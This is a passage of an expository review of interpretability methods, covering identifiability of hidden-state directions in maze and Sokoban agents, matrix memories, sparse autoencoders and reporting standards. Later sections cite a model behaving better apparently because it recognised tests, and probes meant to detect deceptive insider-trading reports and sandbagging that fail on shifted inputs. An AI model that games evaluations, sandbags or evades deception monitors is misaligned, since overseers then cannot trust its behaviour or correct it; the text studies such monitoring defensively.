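Measuring effects at later steps distinguishes a from b only because the agent eventually reads the second number. If the update cleared that number without adding it to the first, interchange along either a or b would change the second score by 2, and n would have no effect at any step.

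### Changes that never reach the output

Control theory has a general way to find directions like k. Take a linear system

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Boₜ,  zₜ = w·hₜ,

where A and B are fixed matrices and oₜ is the observation. If a researcher adds a vector v to the state, the state j steps later differs by Aʲv and the output by w·Aʲv. The observations cancel as long as both runs receive the same ones. The unobservable subspace is the set of vectors v for which

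w·Aʲv = 0 for every j = 0, 1, 2, …

A change in this subspace never affects the output. For a state of d numbers, checking j = 0 to d − 1 is enough because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of those lower powers.

In the maze, A has the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and w is (1, 0, 0). The output's slopes with respect to the original state are

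- (1, 0, 0) at the first junction,
- (1, 1, 0) one step later,
- (1, 1, 0) two steps later.

A vector (x, y, s) is unobservable if x = 0 and x + y = 0, so only multiples of k are unobservable. The null space of the first score alone is the plane spanned by n and k. Steering by a and by a + 5n therefore has the same effect on the first score but not on the second.

Steering by b and by b + 5k will always give the same scores, however long the researcher waits. This tie is less troubling than the earlier ones because the two vectors differ only by 5k, which never influences the agent's turns. It would still mislead anyone trying to find where the agent keeps its step count.

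Later steps add rows of slopes, as extra prompts do, but each step adds only a few, so a large network can still have many first-order ties after a long run. If an agent has 6,144 numbers in its hidden state and four action scores, a run of 120 steps adds at most 480 rows. That leaves at least 5,664 dimensions of first-order ties for that run.

A real agent's actions also affect what it observes. Interchange along direction a at the first junction makes the maze agent turn right instead of left, so it may then see different walls, which may change its memory. Replaying the original observations isolates the edit's effect through memory. Letting the environment respond measures the total effect on behaviour, which is often more useful, but it cannot show that the agent read the edited direction twice.

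### Gradients that are cut off or fade

A gradient can also reveal later effects if it is backpropagated through the updates. The gradient of the second score with respect to the state at the first junction is (1, 1, 0). With the state (1, 1, 5) and a baseline of zeros, this gives attributions of 1 for a, 2 for b, 1 for n and 0 for k, so a and b no longer have the same attribution.

Software often cuts this chain. Computing gradients over a long episode requires storing every intermediate state, so developers commonly propagate them back through only the last few steps, which is called truncated backpropagation through time. If a researcher analyses the maze agent with such code, the gradient of the second score may be zero for everything at the first junction. Then a, b, n and k all tie at 0 because of the truncation, not because of anything in the agent. Interchange avoids this problem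 because it only involves running the network forwards.

Cutting gradients during training affects what the network learns. If the maze agent's developers had cut them between the junctions, training could not have used mistakes at the second junction to directly adjust what the agent stored at the first. But a researcher can still compute the full gradient of the finished network, however its developers trained it.

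Gradients can also shrink over many steps. If each update keeps 90% of a stored number, a change to that number shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps. In a linear system the small gradient is accurate, because the effect of an interchange shrinks by the same factor.

In a nonlinear system, the gradient can vanish while the memory persists. Consider one number x that changes at each step by

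x → tanh(2x).

The stored number x settles near 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there, so it can reliably store a cue of +1 or −1. Near 0.96 the slope of the update is only 0.17, so the gradient of x after five steps with respect to its starting value is about 0.0001. Reducing x by 0.5 also has almost no lasting effect, because the updates pull it back. But an interchange that flips x from −0.96 to 0.96 changes its value by 1.9 at every later step. Testing only with a gradient or a weak steering vector would therefore lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that nothing reads x later.

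Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that started almost identically and measured how the distance between them changed over 1,000 steps. On average, the distance shrank for trained recurrent policies and grew for networks with random weights. Small edits to a trained agent's memory will therefore tend to disappear, so after a long delay many directions will appear to have zero effect.

Nonlinear updates can also make a direction have an effect only on some inputs. If the maze agent added the second copy only after seeing a red floor, n would have no later effect in any maze without a red floor. Calling n "unobservable" would then mean only that no tested run showed an effect.

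### Editing a matrix memory

Some language models have a memory close to the linear system above. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied Gated DeltaNet layers, whose memory is a matrix S. For each token, the layer computes a key p, which works like an address, and a value v, which is the content to store there. The update is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜpₜpₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜpₜvₜᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the forget gate αₜ controls how much of the old memory remains, and βₜ is the strength of the new write. Later tokens read the memory with a vector called a query.

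Subtracting the original run from an edited one removes the new writes, so a change δ to the memory follows

δₜ = αₜ(I − βₜpₜpₜᵀ)δₜ₋₁.

Forget gates shrink an edit to memory, and later writes with a similar key overwrite it. An edit that survives has no effect until a query matches its address. When overwriting is negligible, the change in a token's score is approximately the product of the intervening forget gates, the match between the edit's address and the query, and the match between the edit's content and that token's output vector. Young compared this formula with measured changes for eight atoms and found a median R² of 0.98, so in this model a first-order approximation can predict the effect of a small edit quite accurately. The formula assumes the gates and keys keep their values from the original run, which becomes less realistic as the edit grows.

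The atoms come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the memory matrices, and each has the same form as a single write, one address multiplied by one content. Young replaced one of the model's own writes with an atom, scaled by its code, and compared the final predictions with those of the unedited model. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the atom kept the predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. A random atom with the same code usually did worse than deletion, so deletion is the stricter control. A similar test on Mamba-2, another recurrent language model, gave 88.1%, but one on a larger Qwen model did no better than chance.

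These rates measure how often the atom beats deletion, but not by how much. One atom, F87, has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the model's writes, yet at its usual small size it beat deletion in 93.3% of cases, as often as atoms that closely resemble those writes. The test at that size was too weak to distinguish F87 from those atoms. When Young enlarged F87 to the size of a real write, it disturbed the predictions about thirteen times as much as deletion did, while the atoms that resemble real writes still beat deletion at that size.

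Dictionaries trained from different seeds may also be genuinely tied. The autoencoders produced similar numbers of each type of atom across seeds, but fewer than 1% of the individual atoms recurred with a cosine above 0.9. If the other dictionaries pass the replacement test equally well, the test cannot show which set of atoms matches how the model divides up its memory.

### Randomising part of a memory

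Li and colleagues tested a memory by measuring its effect on behaviour over many steps. Their maze agents normally explore for about 250 steps before settling on a good route. Starting an agent with the hidden state of one that has already settled should let it skip the search, and the researchers tested which parts of that state the agent needs to do so.

To choose the parts, the researchers used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in two sets of measurements whose values correlate as strongly as possible. One set contained hidden states, and the other described each route as a map with high values near the agent's path and lower values further away. The first ten pairs of directions all had correlations above 0.7.

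The researchers then transplanted a settled state but randomised everything outside the best-correlated dimensions. The typical search fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they instead randomised only those dimensions and kept the rest of the settled state, the advantage disappeared. This is a much stricter comparison than a random-direction control, because the part they kept included most of the state.

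The measure also works for memory. If we keep the maze agent's position along b but add a random amount r to the first number and subtract it from the second, the state becomes (c + r, c − r, s). The first score may then be badly wrong, but the second is still 2c. A test of the first turn would suggest that the cue had been damaged, while a test of the whole route would show that most of it had survived. Counting the steps until an agent settles also allows for a few early mistakes.

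The result is good evidence that a particular subspace holds the route information in this type of agent. It does not validate the individual CCA directions, for the same reason that testing dictionary atoms as a set does not validate any single atom.

### Plans in the Sokoban agent

An agent may form a plan long before acting on it, so plans are a natural place to look for delayed effects. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied. A linear probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

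To test a probe with weights p, they made the smallest change to the hidden state that raised its score p·h to a chosen level α:

h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

The interventions also set the scores for competing directions to zero. An intervention succeeded if the agent's behaviour changed as the edited probe predicted. The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternative moves worked without obviously trapping a box. The first column gives the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

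| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In Taufeeque and colleagues' test, the probe for the agent's direction predicts fairly well, but steering with it hardly changes behaviour. As described earlier, Bush and colleagues succeeded in 98.8% of cases when they steered the third layer with probe vectors for the same variable. Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones, a different edit and a different criterion for success. Their low success rate therefore depends on the whole test and not just on the direction, so it isn't enough to conclude that the agent represents its own route without using it.

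In a follow-up study of individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest two reasons for the agent-direction result. The agent's own movement channels affect its action only when it is not pushing a box, but the test also counted moves when it was. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels changed the action in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% with the probe. For boxes, direct edits worked in 86.3% of cases and the probe in 82.5%. The agent-direction result is therefore mainly evidence of a weak test and a poorly chosen direction.

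Some channels behave like n in the maze. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move well before the first happens. The corresponding short-term channel becomes active only after the first box has passed. Until then, changing the long-term channel may not affect the next action, even though the agent will need its content later. Using separate channels also keeps the two plans from interfering, because only the short-term channels suppress competing directions at the same square.

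The ranking of channels reverses when the test covers the whole puzzle instead of just the next action. The most effective place to change a move is a set of four channels that collect the next action from across the board, with a success rate of 99.7%. The next-action test thus identifies where the agent reads out its decision. But these four are among the 37 non-plan channels from the ablation described earlier, and erasing the long-term content of those 37 did far less damage than doing the same to an equal number of plan channels. The whole-puzzle test identifies what the agent has to remember, because the agent can recompute its next action from the observation and the stored plan but can't recompute the plan so easily.

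An edit can also fail because the agent corrects it. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it. The edits had changed only the relevant square, leaving evidence for the original plan elsewhere in the hidden state. If an effect disappears after a few steps, the agent may therefore have used the edited direction and then repaired its memory.

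The 2024 study also trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 numbers at each square in each layer. All of the interpretable atoms corresponded to something that a single channel already represented, and they predicted the agent's next action less well than those channels, with F1 scores 5.9% lower on average. This is likely because the network's gates multiply each number separately, which gives individual channels a role that mixtures of channels don't have. The comparison measures only prediction, so it does not show that edits along the atoms would have worked less well.

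### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Repair matters even more in a network that keeps revising its answer. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two hidden states, a fast low-level one and a slow high-level one. It revises its solution over 16 steps without writing out any reasoning.

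On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero at the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so at the last step lowered it by 26.0. The first drop may be smaller only because the network still has 15 steps to rebuild what it lost, so the early state could be just as important. Any test of a direction in this network measures a combination of how much the network relies on that direction and how easily the network can restore it.

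Results for mazes depended on the type of intervention. Zeroing the high-level state at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the low-level state. But when Rodrigues and Kang inserted states from another maze, the low-level state had the larger effect, reducing the share by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards, while inserting the high-level state did little until the last step. One plausible explanation is that the network rebuilds the high-level state from the low-level one, so the effect of replacing the high-level state once soon disappears, while the effect of zeroing it at every step does not.

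Linear probes could read many variables from both states, often with close to 90% accuracy. For example, they detected violations of the Sudoku row, column and box rules with 87% to 88% accuracy. How good this accuracy is depends on how common violations are. If 85% of cells had none, a probe that always answered "no violation" would be right 85% of the time.

Ablating the probes' directions had small effects on Sudoku and mazes, no different from those of ablating random directions. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role. That is fair, but the network may still use the variables. It could store them along other directions or in many places at once, or recover them at the next step. In any of these cases, removing one direction from a state with 512 numbers per cell would have little effect, whether the direction came from a probe or was random.

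The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders and removed either the 50 most active atoms or 50 random ones.

| Task and measure | 50 most active atoms | 50 random atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 points | −3.40 points |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), correct colours | +1.27 points | +1.28 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang interpret this as evidence of a distributed code, in which many parts of the state contribute to the effect. But their procedure encodes the state, sets some codes to zero and passes on the reconstruction. It then measures the effect relative to the unmodified network, so both columns include any damage caused by the reconstruction itself. Most atoms in a sparse dictionary are inactive at any moment, so removing 50 random ones should change little. If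 the reconstruction error causes most of both drops, the two columns would match even if a few atoms contributed nearly all of the state's effect.

Reconstructing the state without removing any atoms would separate these explanations. Ranking the atoms by their effect on the output instead of their activity would also be a fairer way to find the important ones. Without these checks, the near-equality is at least as much evidence of a weak test as of a distributed code.

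The original network learned from gradients that reached only the final updates, which might have prevented it from forming compact features. To test this, Rodrigues and Kang trained two new networks on Sudoku, one with this shortcut and one with gradients that ran back through the updates within each step. In the network with the shortcut, removing the most active atoms lowered accuracy by 1.59 points, and removing random atoms lowered it by 1.37. In the network with the longer gradients, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

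The paper concludes that the shortcut does not cause the distributed code, since the most active atoms had no advantage in either network. But we would also expect a shared drop of almost 30 points if the second network were much more sensitive to reconstruction error. The experiment shows that how gradients flow in training can greatly change a network's response to the same kind of edit. It leaves open whether full gradients would produce more compact memories.

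In a well-controlled test, sparse atoms can steer a robot better than random ones. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, held single atoms at a high value while the robot policy OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 types of motion, the share of steps in which the arm moved as expected rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92, while random features of the same size did not steer the arm. However, these atoms concern the coming movement, and the researchers renewed the edit at every step, so its effect did not have to persist in memory.

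### Two equally decodable traits in a language-model agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) compared two directions that predict equally well. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. It worked as an agent that could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user a question. Yap trained probes on a dictionary's codes and turned each probe into a steering vector by summing the dictionary's atoms, each multiplied by its probe weight.

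Yap used the same dictionary at the same layer for two of the five traits, eagerness to use tools and a tendency to take bolder actions (which Yap calls risk calibration). The vectors for these two traits were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.065. In the table, "other tool calls" means any call except a question to the user. The effects come from Yap's summary of the best condition for each trait, although some other settings gave the tool-use vector larger effects.

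| | Tool-use eagerness | Risk calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Length of the vector | 23.84 | 22.45 |
| Effect on other tool calls (Cohen's d) | +0.39 | 0.00 |
| Effect on questions to the user (Cohen's d) | −0.60 | −0.51 |
| Runs with no tool calls at all | 26% | 70% |

Without steering, 38% of runs had no tool calls. Yap concludes that the tool-use direction causes behaviour while the risk direction only predicts it. There is good evidence elsewhere that a good probe does not guarantee a good steering vector, but these two directions are weaker evidence for this than they appear in the table.

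The risk vector made the agent stop asking questions and often stop using tools altogether. This could be an effect of that specific direction or of any large disturbance. At the strength in the table, the tool-use vector was almost 13 times the typical size of the model's state, and a random vector that large might have had the same effect. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

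The tool-use effect is also uncertain. The average number of other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 4.00, but a d of 0.39 implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls in the steered runs. A few runs with very many calls, mostly web searches, must account for much of the increase. A separate comparison in the same study gives the risk vector a d of 0.26 on this measure at a lower strength, which is inconsistent with its reported best of 0.00. With 50 runs per condition, the evidence for opposite effects is weak, and the missing control further limits the test.

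The study's five trait vectors are a more interesting candidate for a tie, because all of them made the agent less likely to ask the user for help even though they were nearly perpendicular to one another. Yap describes this as a single tendency to act independently. Some of the agreement comes from the measure, which counts a run as autonomous if it contains no questions, even when the agent does nothing. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. Recording which tools the agent uses therefore separates at least some of the vectors that look alike by question count.

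The effect of the autonomy vector also depended on when it was added. Adding it throughout a run raised other tool calls by a d of 1.01, and adding it only while the model read its input raised them by 0.61. Adding it only while the model wrote its response had an effect of 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so a researcher who steered only then would have found no sign that the direction mattered.

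Yap proposes that the model decides while reading whether to ask or act, and that its recurrent layers carry the decision forward. The timing results support the claim that the model decides while reading. But the attention layers can also retrieve information from the edited input while the model writes, so the experiment does not show which of the two forms of memory carries the decision.

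## What it takes to claim that a feature has been found

Researchers who say they have found a feature may mean any of five things. The table lists these claims roughly in order of strength, with what each one does not settle in the maze.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: a probe can read the variable from the state | Accuracy on new runs, compared with the same probe on a randomised network | a, b and n all give the cue without error |
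| Control: moving the state along the direction changes behaviour | A larger effect than random directions of the same length | a and b can both reverse the first turn |
| Use: the network relies on the direction in ordinary runs | Interchange and ablation that keep the state near its normal range, compared with whole-state patching | a and b have equal effects on the first turn |
| Uniqueness: no other direction would do as well | A stated list of rivals, each of which fails a test that the candidate passes | Only b matches whole-state patching at both junctions |
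| Meaning: the direction stands for a human concept | A label that predicts activity and effects in new cases, including near misses | "The cue" and "a plan to turn right" both fit b |

Even the claim that a feature can be decoded from hidden states needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper similarly shows that when the weights of BERT, a language model, are set at random, a probe can still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review is positive. A random network scrambles the words of a sentence without erasing them, so the probe can do this even though the network has learned nothing.

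Changing the output by pushing the hidden state along a direction does not show that the network normally uses that direction, because the push may work through a route that ordinary runs never take, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged does not settle whether the network uses the ablated information either, since the network may have a second copy of it.

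Two labels can fit a direction equally well even when tests distinguish it from other directions. For example, the agent always turns right after seeing a cue of +1, so one could call b a memory of the cue or a plan for the turn. A researcher could separate the two if the agent had also learned to obey a sign reversing the rule, but for this agent the cue always determines the turn. *Case Study*, an online checklist for dictionary atoms, points out a further problem with their labels. People usually derive an atom's label from the texts that activate it most, so its activity on those texts doesn't test the label.

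Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

### The audit of feature 17,491

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for dictionary atoms that are more active when GPT-2 Small fails. They gave the model 300 prompts from the two-name task, and it answered 239 correctly and 61 incorrectly. They encoded the states at layer 8 with a public dictionary of 24,576 atoms and compared each atom's average code on the failed and successful prompts.

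Atom 17,491 had the largest difference between failures and successes, with an average code of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes (Cohen's d of 2.93). An automatic label described it as responding to encryption and security keys. In each prompt, one person gave someone else one of eight objects, and the atom was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

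This could mean that GPT-2 processes ordinary keys as if they were cryptographic ones, and that this disrupts its prediction of the name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi believed roughly this at first, then ran three checks.

The most direct test was ablation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the atom's contribution from the state at every token, and accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. If the atom alone had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards that of the other prompts. They conclude that the atom is not a sufficient cause at this layer, but ablation only tests whether the failures depend on the atom. Testing sufficiency would require adding the atom to prompts about a book or a drink and checking whether GPT-2 starts to fail. The next nine atoms had a d between 2.66 and 2.90. If several of these can each cause the failure, removing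 one atom would not prevent it.

They also trained a classifier to predict failure from the 768 raw numbers in the state. It had an AUC of 0.929, against 0.927 for a classifier that used the 100 atoms with the largest differences, so the dictionary added no predictive power. (The AUC is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, so guessing gives 0.5.) The dictionary computes its codes from the raw state, which must therefore contain the same information, so this result isn't evidence against a causal role for atom 17,491. That atom alone had an AUC of 0.839, but checking whether the prompt contains "keys" would give 0.838, so the atom predicts failure no better than a word search.

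Finally, they generated four more sets of 300 prompts. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts in every set, so the effect on behaviour is real. But atom 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Atom 7,536 came first in two of the new sets, and atoms 19,149 and 10,960 in one each. These three had ranked second, third and fifth in the original set, nearly tied with atom 17,491. All the sets used the same dictionary, so this check doesn't show whether a retrained dictionary would contain any of these atoms.

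The audit supports decodability, since the atom's activity shows that a prompt mentions keys. Nobody tested control, the ablation gave no sign of use, and several other atoms did about as well. The label is at best too narrow, because the atom responds to keys that one person hands to another. An automated rating had given the label 96 out of 100.

The scoring may also explain the failures, because it accepts only the correct name as the first word of the answer, and "gave the keys to" can naturally continue with "the". Reading the 42 wrong answers would show whether GPT-2 had confused the names or begun a different phrase.

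### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A small sample of prompts might explain the near-tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The researchers tried every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that joins the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, the neurons of such a circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange test, including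 some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection can also count separately. But the result shows that an explanation can pass a strict causal test perfectly without being the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

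### Three proposals for reporting

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which candidates their evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). For the GPT-2 audit, this would mean reporting that at least four atoms, and probably many mixtures of them, distinguish the failures about equally well.

How small the class must be depends on the task. Any invertible linear mixing of the variables is harmless for a yes-or-no classifier, because a researcher can refit the classifier to the mixture. Steering may require only finding the right subspace for a concept. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires finding the individual directions.

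In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For example, interpreting the ablation of atom 17,491 as evidence against a role for "keys" in the failures would require assuming that removing one atom removes everything the state contains about the word. Stating that assumption would have made it look doubtful, because the list included nine close rivals.

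Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. This is weaker evidence that authors neglect those assumptions than it appears, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely show such a section. A separate audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated section. However, six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part, so authors may more often scatter their assumptions through a paper than leave them out.

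*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate that should come with a margin of error. Researchers first choose the questions an explanation has to answer, the set of candidate explanations and a measure of error. If several candidates do equally well, they report all of them. In the GPT-2 audit, repeatedly resampling the original 300 prompts could have shown how uncertain the ranking was without any new data. Comparisons with randomised networks can also take little computation, since 20 networks allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

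The paper distinguishes two sources of ties. Several predictors may fit the same data, in which case restricting the set of candidates can help. Or the network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, which calls for more targeted interventions. Asking fewer questions never helps, because a candidate that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset of them.

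A preference for simplicity won't always help either. The second maze agent's score is the average of the two copies of the cue, and swapping the copies changes nothing about the agent. So if the candidates are single numbers in the state, simplicity gives no reason to choose one copy over the other.

Any of the three proposals would have cast doubt on the story about cryptographic keys. They show when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, but choosing one still takes another experiment or a justified assumption. We can write down the full equivalence class for the maze but not for a large network, so in practice a report will list only the alternatives that someone has looked for.

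### Are directions the right units?

All of this assumes that there is a correct direction to find. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent many features as directions, which the author considers well supported. The strong version is that they represent nearly all features this way, which is much more speculative.

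The essay's best example is a chess program, which may choose a strong move because it searched thousands of continuations and this move came out ahead. The preference is clear from the program's behaviour, but the program may not represent the reason anywhere. A language model could likewise have a disposition, such as pursuing a goal, without a hidden-state direction that represents it.

The essay also warns that a large dictionary may give a combination of features its own atom. In the maze, for example, one atom could stand for "cue +1 after five steps".

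If a concept occupies a plane, or has no fixed location, the claim of uniqueness is false for every direction, and more runs will not change that. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each a partial view of the same representation. This objection does not affect claims of decodability or control. The essay's author accepts that it does not rule out searching for examples of worrying representations either. A catalogue of directions is much weaker support for a guarantee that a network contains nothing dangerous, because it omits whatever the network does not represent as a direction.

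### If two directions do the same job

A simple reply to most of these worries is that if two directions serve the same function, it may not matter which is the real one.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for judging interpretability methods by measurable tasks that stand in for larger safety goals. The company's interpretability team now works this way, having given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They learned something important before releasing the model, without showing that the vector was unique.

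In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretability should generally be evaluated by the concrete decisions and interventions it enables. Physics offers some support for this standard. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient.

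The pragmatic standard can also be stricter than the usual measures. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction in sparse autoencoders, but felt it had learned little about whether they worked. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on sparse codes would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that the prediction was largely false. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic approach as one of six research programmes in the field and consider none of them best for every purpose.

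The reply works for many purposes. Someone who wants to know the cue in ordinary maze runs can read it from a, b or n, and gains nothing by choosing between them.

The Sonnet example is less straightforward because the researchers wanted to learn something from the changed behaviour. A vector that removes the model's awareness of being tested and a vector that directly encourages bad behaviour could both raise the rate from 0% to 8%. Only the first would show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. The second would itself cause the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover, so the researchers' conclusion depends heavily on which kind of vector they used.

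### When the inputs shift

Equivalent directions can also stop being equivalent. Suppose the maze's designers add a second sign partway down the corridor that sometimes corrects the cue. The agent updates only its first number in response. After a cue of +1 and a correction to −1, the state at the junction is (−1, 1, 5), and the agent correctly turns left. The table compares this run with an ordinary one in which the cue was −1. The edit, an interchange with a run whose state is (1, 1, 5), is meant to make the agent turn right.

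| Direction | Cue reading, ordinary run | Cue reading, corrected run | Score after edit, ordinary run | Score after edit, corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| n | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The three monitors always agreed before, but now they produce three different outputs, and the one built on n is wrong with high confidence. The edit along b used to work as well as the edit along a, but now it leaves the agent undecided. Someone who had tested only one direction could not have predicted these failures from the original runs.

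Something similar happens to deception monitors. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model answered honestly or deceptively in role-play scenarios. They tested it on other kinds of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They also tried using only some of the first 100 principal components of the role-play data. The table gives the AUC.

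| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, whole state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, about 15 components chosen using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the information was still in the state. The original probe used a direction that did not transfer, although other directions in the same training data did. It was hard to tell from the role-play data alone which directions would transfer. The components with the most variance worked much less well on these two datasets, as did the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily.

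The 15 components are a best case, since choosing them required labels from the new data. The 19 components are more encouraging because a language model chose them without seeing the new data. It read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This selection closed 78% of the gap to the best case for insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. The study covers one layer of one model and did not test whether that model uses any of these components.

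Other studies of monitors report the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes perform poorly on long texts and conversations with several turns. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) narrows the choice in another way. It builds components from prompts that ask a model to play harmful and harmless characters. Across ten datasets, probes restricted to these components generalised better than probes on the raw state.

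Developers should test their monitors on shifted inputs, and a pragmatist can treat these tests as just better tasks. But developers can't collect every kind of input in advance. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would hold on that task but fail on the real one. Knowing why candidates tie helps developers find inputs that would separate them. In the maze, a, b and n give the same reading only because the two copies agree, so developers should look for runs in which something might change one copy and not the other.

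### Checks that break ties

Six kinds of check can separate tied candidates. The table applies them to the maze and lists possible ways to continue the GPT-2 audit.

| Check | In the maze | For feature 17,491 |
|---|---|---|
| More outputs and later steps | Score both junctions | Record the model's scores for both names and for "the" |
| More varied inputs | Include runs where the two copies disagree | Try "the key", "the padlock" and piano keys |
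| Information from the weights | Look up which numbers the score depends on | Find which atoms affect the attention heads that choose the name |
| Rival candidates | Test a, b and their blends in the same runs | Ablate the top ten atoms separately and together |
| Repeated seeds | Retrain the agent | Retrain the dictionary and draw new prompts |
| Positive control | Confirm that whole-state patching changes the score | Remove the average difference between keys prompts and book prompts |

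More outputs help only up to a point. When Méloux and colleagues trained their small networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. More inputs help if they separate variables that previously changed together. A thousand more prompts about "the keys" would give a very precise estimate of the failure rate but would not distinguish the atoms that detect the word from one another.

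Weights are often the easiest new information to get, since the researcher already has them. In a deep network, though, a direction can affect the output through many later layers, so the next layer's weights show only part of its effect. The researcher also cannot tell from the weights which states the agent will encounter, so the weights alone cannot identify the encoding direction.

Rival directions should come from more than one method and be given the same test at the same strength. Comparing them run by run is better than comparing their averages. If ablating the top ten atoms together restored GPT-2's accuracy while ablating each one alone did not, that would suggest several redundant copies of the signal. If ablating all ten had no effect either, the cause might lie at an earlier layer or in a part of the state that the dictionary misses.

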